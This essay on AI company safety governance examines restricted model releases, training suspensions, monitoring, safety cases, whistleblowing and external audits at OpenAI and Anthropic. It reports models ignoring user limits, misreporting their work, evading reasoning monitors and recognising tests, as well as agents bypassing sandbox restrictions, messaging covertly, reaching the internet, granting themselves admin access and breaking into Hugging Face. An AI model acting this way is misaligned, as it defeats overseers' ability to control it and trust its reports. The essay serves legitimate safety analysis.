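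OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users due to get it within days. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This remedy fit the danger reasonably well, because an accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet could use Astra without getting its full ability to break into computers.

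OpenAI warned that the safeguards could still slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or the Codex programming tool might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. If these interruptions are frequent, OpenAI should be willing to relax a safeguard that good evidence shows is unnecessary.

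OpenAI went further and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

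Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. A model that stops at the first obstacle is not very useful, but one trained to push through obstacles may treat a user's restriction as another obstacle. OpenAI decided to withhold the model, look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout is fairly good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch there. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests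 it failed may leave the underlying problem in place, so a company needs evidence from other tests.

That warning became relevant on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's system card, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported on its work. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect but still worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness in November that it would not accept in September.

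Other results make the scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that if alignment scores merely stay similar, OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as the problem gets harder. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions, but the most useful evidence would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, along with results from new tests that nobody had used to correct the model.

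### One skipped test, found at three different times

Suppose staff forget to test whether a hosted model can help someone make a biological weapon. The test takes a week. As before, there is a 2% chance that the model has this ability, and the test detects 80% of models that do.

If someone notices the day before launch that a test was not run, the company should delay for a week and run it. Users lose little, because they don't have the model yet, and the public is not exposed to it while staff investigate. If the test suggests a problem, the company can check whether the problem is real without withdrawing the model from customers. It should still record the mistake and find out why nobody noticed it until just before launch.

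A day after launch, almost all the harm a dangerous model might do is still in the future. If customers would normally use the model for 18 months, they have had it for about 0.2% of that time. Few of them have built it into their work, so suspending it now would disrupt customers less than suspending it later. For a danger this serious, the company should suspend the model, or at least block requests about dangerous biology if it has a reliable way to do so, until staff have the result. It should also immediately tell the person who approved the launch, because they believed the review was complete.

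If the model then fails the missing test, the company should keep it suspended until it has adequate safeguards, or restore the previous model for customers who need one. Staff should search the first day's conversations for anyone who obtained dangerous help. If the test had been for an irritating tone instead, the company could have left the model available throughout.

After a year, two-thirds of the expected use is over. If, as in the earlier example, a year without visible harm has cut the risk only to about 1%, a pass on the late test would reduce it to about 0.2%. Many businesses may now depend on the model, so a sudden suspension would do more damage. Stronger models are probably available. If they have passed their own reviews, withdrawing the old model would simply move its users to something safer, but if they have the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, withdrawing it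 would achieve very little.

So the company will usually have a weaker case for suspending the model if it discovers the missing test after a year. It could block the riskiest biological requests during the week of testing and keep everything else running. But it will have far more to do besides testing the model. It has to tell anyone who relied on the original report that the test never took place, and check whether later models skipped the same test or were exempted because they resembled this one. Other tests are probably missing too, since nobody noticed this gap for a year.

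A late result is also harder to interpret. After a year, testers have better tools and know more about how to draw out a model's full capabilities, so the model may fail a test it would have passed before launch. Attackers can use better tools too, so the company has to act on the new result. Staff could also rerun the test with the tools they had at launch to judge how much the original mistake mattered.

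If the company had published the weights, it would have had a good remedy the day before launch. A day later, it could only have hoped that few people had downloaded them. The test would still be worth running a year later, because governments and other defenders could learn from a bad result what to prepare for.

### How to keep a re-review from becoming a formality

People who repeat a review usually know which answer their company wants, because it has already announced the model, signed up customers and perhaps told investors what it expects to earn. For the second review to be honest, they have to be able to reach the opposite conclusion.

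Courts that leave flawed rules in force have had the same concern. In *Fertilizer Institute v. EPA* (1991), judges left in place some exemptions that the US Environmental Protection Agency had made without a proper public consultation. They stressed that the agency still had to restart the process "without giving preference to the exemptions left in place in the interim", in a passage Daugirdas quotes in the New York University Law Review. Reviewers of an AI model already on sale should likewise decide whether they would release it now if it were not. Customers' reliance on the model can affect how the company withdraws it, but is not evidence of how dangerous it is.

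Daugirdas also points out that by the time a court sends a rule back, the agency has often closed the file and moved its staff to other work. An AI company may move its evaluators to the next model within days of a launch, so it should assign people and computing power to the re-review as soon as it decides to leave the model available.

At least some of the people who repeat the review should be new. Someone who recommended the launch has a reason to conclude that it was a good idea. The original staff know the model and the test software best, so they could run the tests and answer questions, while people who took no part in the first decision interpret the results and make the recommendation.

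The company should write down in advance how many times it will run the test, as well as what result would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model. The test in the example misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If staff run it three times, the runs are independent, and they accept any pass, they will approve a dangerous model about 49% of the time, even if each run is sound.

Reviewers also need a practical way to reverse the release. The company should keep the earlier version ready to run and warn large customers that the approval is provisional. It should also set a date on which access narrows automatically unless the reviewers have approved the model again. Otherwise, managers can delay the re-review indefinitely while the model earns money. Users could suffer if staff miss the date for an innocent reason, so the company might allow one short extension and publish its reason.

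Judging a company by how often its re-reviews change the decision requires many cases. In the example, a properly run test stops 6.5% of models, so twenty honest re-reviews in a row would all confirm the original decision about a quarter of the time. Fifty would do so only about 3% of the time, but no company is likely to publish that many. For a single re-review, a dated statement of what result would have made the company withdraw the model is much better evidence.

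## What if the flawed review concerned training or internal use?

A review held at launch can't prevent harm a model causes earlier, while staff are training it, testing it or using it for their work. Some models never reach a launch review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework generally requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. Apart from the disputed clause on large-scale internal deployment, neither document clearly required a decision before OpenAI trained and tested a less dangerous research model that it never meant to release.

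### A model that published its own results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an early warning from the internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and things went wrong after the company let some employees use it under monitoring.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this persistence.

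OpenAI suspended employees' access. Before restoring it to a limited group, staff wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. They also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor has to follow the whole session because a series of steps can do harm even if each one looks acceptable.

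Staff then replayed some of the earlier sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But one missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its part of the system, and it did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI may have rated it as minor because the damage would have been confined to a small area. If OpenAI rated it that way because nothing happened, the rating depended on luck, since the safeguards had not stopped the command.

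Suspending the model also could not retract what it had published. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak did little harm because the post only explained how to train a small model faster, but leaking a newly discovered security flaw would have been more harmful.

The suspension was still a reasonable remedy, since OpenAI had limited access, noticed the problem and repaired the safeguards before restoring access. But it did not apply the lesson about monitoring to its cybersecurity evaluations, which had no such monitor when they went wrong in July.

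### Decisions to carry on

Staff had several chances to stop the work before OpenAI's unreleased research model led the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, although the agents were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

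On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity took an internal service offline. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and similar credentials, and rebuilt the service. Evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it. Those leaders treated the outage mainly as a security fault and repaired it as one. The agents had been breaking rules to finish their tasks, and the repair did not change that. Whoever let the evaluations restart in effect approved them again, assuming the rebuilt service had removed the danger.

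The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is harder to fault without knowing exactly what they saw, since security teams deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right for July, when the agents had already caused an outage and staff had stopped to make repairs anyway.

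IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. But most of the evidence about the early decisions comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the start of the response on 5 July.

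### The assumptions behind the evaluation

OpenAI assumed that its sandbox would contain the agents. Staff had tested it, but each agent's small chance of escape adds up to a large one when many agents are trying. Suppose an evaluation runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets out is about 63%. If the agents can also leave each other messages, the first to escape can tell the rest how.

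OpenAI also assumed that evaluations were less risky than other work. It had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but used it mostly on large training runs and employees' use of models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company considered these the highest-risk work. The monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach, even though the models were asked to find and exploit security flaws under fewer safeguards than a released product has.

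OpenAI had a good reason to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse, since refusals hide its abilities. But a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning doesn't stop it from attempting the task, so OpenAI could have kept one running without distorting the result.

The tasks deserved more scrutiny. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A reviewer could have limited how long an agent kept trying and given it an acceptable way to stop. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have been a mistake, because they are useful for measuring progress.

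OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. This may have made the model more likely to do the same in the evaluation. A review of the evaluation alone could have missed this, so staff would have needed to examine the earlier training too.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' activity with its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, since staff by then knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but 30 hours is a wide margin. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the alert, since staff received one on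 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

### What OpenAI suspended

OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times in 2026:

| When | What stopped | What changed before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Employees' use of the long-horizon model | New tests, further training and monitoring of whole sessions |
| After the breach came to light in July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Stronger isolation, with staff checking each job individually |
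| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Staff attacked and strengthened the research systems and extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller trial runs, checks on safeguards and new rules for training environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Attempts to break containment, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

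*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* gives the date on which the largest run restarted. Some smaller jobs were still on hold on 18 August because staff had not yet moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research, which makes sense because a company that stops everything also stops the work it needs to do before restarting.

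OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also monitors all other work with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The company has also changed its rule for responding to alerts. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If 19 of every 20 such alerts are false and each needless pause wastes an hour, the company loses 19 hours for each real problem it stops, far less than the two weeks of training it gave up in August.

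In its posts about the July and August suspensions, OpenAI did not name the person or body that approved a restart. After the breach, the company promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough. For a public release, OpenAI's leadership formally accepts the remaining risk, but outsiders can't tell who accepted it when these runs resumed. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the approver's position and the date of approval, without naming junior staff.

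### The September halt

On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error, reached the internet and queried an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had improved its monitoring since July, but its containment failed again. Infocom, a Greek technology site citing TechCrunch, reports that users' images leaked in what appears to be the same incident, so even a quick response may not have prevented all harm.

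OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The company had kept some internet connections after July for services such as logging and identity checks, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The summer repairs had therefore been too narrow. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

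The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is modest, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had combined several previously unknown flaws, which was not a trivial exploit. The Tribune attributes the decision to resume only to the company.

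OpenAI published these details on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had described other weaknesses the day before, from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch whatever escapes its sandboxes, so someone outside the company should check those fixes in particular.

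### Anthropic's suspensions and its later delay

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Before an evaluation resumes, staff need to show that the model can't reach systems outside the test. Before training resumes, they also need to show that the environment doesn't reward the model for breaking rules, because the model may carry that habit into other work. In both cases, the company should record who accepted the evidence.

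Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Infocom reports that the company described the delay as independent of any security incidents. Business Today, summarizing an Axios report, adds that Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security. On this account the delay was a precaution, so it is not evidence that an earlier review was defective. It suggests that a company can slow down without waiting for a failure, though outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its reasons.

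### A safety case for training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for training frontier models by reinforcement learning, with safety cases as the eventual aim. Under the proposal, a developer should document why a training run is safe enough before continuing it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

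Staff would check training tasks for ways to cheat and penalise models that exploited them. They would use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes, after analysing whether that was safe. They would keep records that nobody could alter and use monitors that automatically paused dangerous runs. They would also set a limit beforehand on how often a model could recognise that it was being tested, and block further progress if the model exceeded it.

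*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, which during training includes the sandbox, the tools and the monitors. A safety case for the July evaluation might have included the claims that the agents could not reach the internet, that they could not communicate, and that staff would notice if they did. What the internal team saw in May would have contradicted the first two claims. If staff had been required to report such contradictions to whoever approved the safety case, that person could have stopped the evaluation before July.

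OpenAI doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A model also changes during training, so a safety argument that was sound at the start may be wrong by the end. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the runs behind the research model. A useful safety case would therefore state in advance how much of this behaviour should stop the run.

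The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, so they would not have covered employees' use of the long-horizon model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the measures would be enough, but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

OpenAI soon made part of the idea compulsory. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's November announcement that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Six weeks earlier, the company had said it was working towards safety cases. The article doesn't identify who approves them, but the requirement is still an improvement on July because someone now has to approve an argument that the work is safe before it starts.

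On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

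The proposal would measure a model's progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Infocom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could therefore miss part of what made the July agents dangerous, since they did the most damage when they reasoned at great length. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations, which would have to detect what perplexity misses.

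### Does OpenAI fix safety only after failures?

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI deals with safety problems only once they emerge, and that this practically guarantees failures. He cites the Hugging Face breach and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in enough redundancy that a single failure or human error shouldn't cause a disaster.

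The order of events largely supports him. OpenAI extended monitoring to all its frontier evaluations after agents had escaped from an unmonitored one. It cut off internet access during frontier training after a second escape. OpenAI had learned the value of close monitoring from the long-horizon model, but did not apply that lesson to similar risks elsewhere until after the breach.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample than its slowdown of Astra in August, because staff found the problem in testing and the public never got the model. In August, the company also acted on test results suggesting a dangerous ability, and it said at the time that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face exploits, according to Axios. But OpenAI's later technical report describes another model from the same family using material left behind by earlier agents to give itself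 administrator access to an internal system, so the company had an actual incident to worry about as well.

OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from what happens, by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is true, and nuclear engineers and aviation experts also learned many lessons from accidents. But the argument supports small trials with reliable limits better than it supports evaluations that nobody is monitoring. Robinson's criticism is strongest where OpenAI let a model take risks before the company could reliably notice and stop them.

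Some of the later changes do provide the redundancy he wants. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works separately from the job's software. If Control Room fails, no research job can get output from a model, so a fault should stop the work rather than leave it unsupervised.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, Control Room accounts for about 1% of the delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often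 staff use it. Control Room also cannot stop a program that an agent has already started on another company's computers.

Robinson made his criticism under his own name, and outsiders can compare much of it with OpenAI's reports. A November Axios report about fears among employees at OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to assess. Business Today's summary attributes it to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Some employees reportedly think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety.

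Two dozen sources suggest that the worry extends beyond one or two unhappy employees, but they don't show how common it is. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. The report's technical claim that some advanced models conceal their reasoning is easier to check, and it fits OpenAI's published finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading a monitor.

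OpenAI told Axios it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost, but acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

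## Who finds defects and judges whether they are material?

An insider is often the first to notice a process defect, such as an engineer who knows that a test never ran. Official channels for reporting are therefore important, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have them for staff who think the company has broken its own safety framework. An employee can also take a worry to a journalist, which may start a public argument, but the journalist can't open the company's files or make it repeat a test.

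### A report at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's separate policy on reporting noncompliance with the RSP, an engineer who suspects that a team skipped a required step can either ask an informal question or file a report. Anthropic released the current version of the policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.

The informal route was new in this version, and it suits an engineer who isn't sure what a rule requires. A colleague who knows the policy well may settle the matter in five minutes. But an informal question does not trigger an investigation, so if the colleague is mistaken, the engineer may accept the answer and the defect will remain.

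Anthropic accepts anonymous formal reports through a system called NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. In the December 2025 version of the policy that AIWI examined, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, staff can now go either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if the investigation supports the report, and to document its findings. Every quarter it updates the board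 on the reports it has received, including those it could not substantiate.

The weak point is that the officer approves releases, oversees how staff carry out the policy, decides what its wording means and also receives complaints that someone has broken it. If the engineer reports that a release lacked a required test, the report goes to the officer, who may have approved that release and might sincerely conclude that the wording never required the test. It is also unclear whether such a report concerns the officer's conduct or only the testers'. Anthropic could avoid the problem by having someone else investigate any report about a release the officer approved.

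### Anthropic's materiality rule

If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves "a material safety risk", it must promptly notify the board instead of waiting for the quarterly update, and it may also tell the public. Anthropic does not define "material".

Much depends on whether a defect counts as "material", because a report of one that doesn't can take up to three months to reach the directors. A report that Anthropic confirms at a random point in the quarter will wait about six weeks on average. That delay is fine for a missing signature, but much too long for a skipped biological weapons test on a model that the public is already using.

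The quarterly update makes it harder to hide a report by calling it immaterial, because the directors eventually hear about it. How well they can judge whether Anthropic classified the report correctly depends on how much detail the update gives. They couldn't judge this from an entry saying only that one report was received and resolved.

Anthropic's rule also covers too little, because it is based on the risk to safety and not on whether anyone can still rely on the review. A false report that reviewers had approved a harmless feature might involve no material safety risk, so the directors might not learn for months that an executive had misled them. Anthropic could define "material" by how severe the possible harm is, how close the model is to a threshold, and whether another check covered the gap. It could also count any false statement to the board about a review as material.

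Outsiders can't tell how well the channel works. Anthropic has committed to monitoring it through internal and external reviews, and AIWI wants companies to publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how often people who made reports suffered retaliation. These figures would help, but a low number of reports could mean either that staff saw few problems or that they didn't trust the channel.

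### OpenAI's two routes

At OpenAI, the same engineer would first have to classify the problem. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's AI policies, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns someone to gather documents and interview the people involved. The person who made the report should normally hear back within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team for a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The team and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this was the case, or escalate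 the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the lighter process. Many safety concerns are good-faith disagreements about whether a test was adequate, and an investigator looking for a culprit would do little to settle them. But someone has to check the records to establish whether a test took place at all. Under OpenAI's categories, a deliberately skipped test would go to an investigator and a forgotten one to a discussion, yet the person reporting a missing test usually can't know whether it was skipped on purpose. Compliance could first check the records for any step alleged to have been skipped, and consider intent later.

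AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and says it at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy covers far more than Anthropic's, which deals only with the RSP. But AIWI found that OpenAI's policy has no right of appeal, no direct path to the safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no commitment to report regularly to the board. OpenAI (2026) says only that it may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee. Anthropic's promise of quarterly updates is clearly better for directors, who otherwise depend on Compliance to decide what they need to hear.

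### Internal audit and the three lines

A reporting channel works only if someone recognises a defect and is willing to report it. An auditor can look for defects even when nobody has complained.

Many large companies organise this work by the "three lines" model, which separates the people who run a process, the people who supervise it and the people who audit it. At an AI company, the first line would be the staff who train the model, test it and prepare the launch. The second would be those who set the rules and challenge the testers' work, such as a compliance team or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The third is internal audit. Its staff work for the company but report to the board, and they check whether the testers and supervisors are doing their jobs.

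For example, Anthropic ran some evaluations in 2024 without basic elicitation techniques. A supervisor with a checklist could have sent the results back before anyone relied on them. An internal auditor would later have checked the software settings for some of the evaluations to see which techniques the testers had used, and asked why the supervisor had accepted results without the basic ones. The auditor would need to decide only whether the company's method of catching weak tests was working, not whether the model was dangerous.

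Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has applied the three lines model to AI and argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function. He thinks it could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Recognising them is particularly hard in AI, where testers often disagree about what a good evaluation looks like.

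Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the RSP regularly, but the policy does not specify who does the review or whom they answer to. If the Responsible Scaling Officer's staff do it, the review is supervision rather than an audit. The board would do better to choose the auditors itself and receive their findings directly.

Auditors usually check a sample, which tends to catch common lapses but often misses rare ones. If staff get one step in ten wrong, an auditor who checks 20 steps at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If they get one in fifty wrong, the chance is only about 33%. For the few steps that protect against catastrophe, the auditor should therefore check every release.

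### Outside reviews of compliance

The company pays its internal auditors, so an outside reviewer may be able to speak more freely, and the public has more reason to believe the result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having an independent party assess whether a company follows its framework. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. The paper distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

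Anthropic's yearly outside review checks whether the company complied with its main procedural commitments, not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic doesn't promise in the RSP to publish the result, which limits the review's value to everyone else.

Such a reviewer would start with the version of the policy in force on the day of the decision and list the steps it required. Most of the evidence would be dated records. Test logs show when an evaluation ran and with what settings, minutes show what an advisory group approved, and access logs show when the first user got the model. With these records, a reviewer could have quickly resolved much of the dispute over Microsoft's test in India and the three GPT-4 features. Interviews help a reviewer find steps that left no record and learn whether people read the reports they approved.

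A reviewer would have more trouble with the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewer could learn from the records whether Anthropic had ever determined that the rule on internal models applied, but not what "significant" means. They would have to choose an interpretation of the word or report that compliance depended on how it was interpreted. Reporting the ambiguity would at least oblige the company to deal with it before the next release.

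There is little direct evidence that compliance reviews make AI companies safer. The best evidence concerns outsiders who examined technical work. METR found that Anthropic had misreported its survey on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week pilot. These results show that outsiders can find what staff missed, but they don't show that a yearly check of procedures would do the same.

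Investigators need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Their report is still useful, but it should not be treated as an exhaustive search for defects.

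MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one attempt to make such differences visible. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Labelling reviews this way would stop a company from presenting a six-day visit as a full audit.

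### The assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and then, on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
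| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training | Six weeks at first; no public results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

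ITPro reports that, depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Apollo is sending six people. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

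Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

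The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is approved. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that a manager ignored a failed test. If no document shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

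There is a case for requiring confirmation, since an assessor shouldn't publish rumors as fact. It is much harder to defend requiring assessors to involve the company before they speak to an employee who volunteers to talk, because the employee most likely to know about a defect may be the least willing to let managers know about the conversation.

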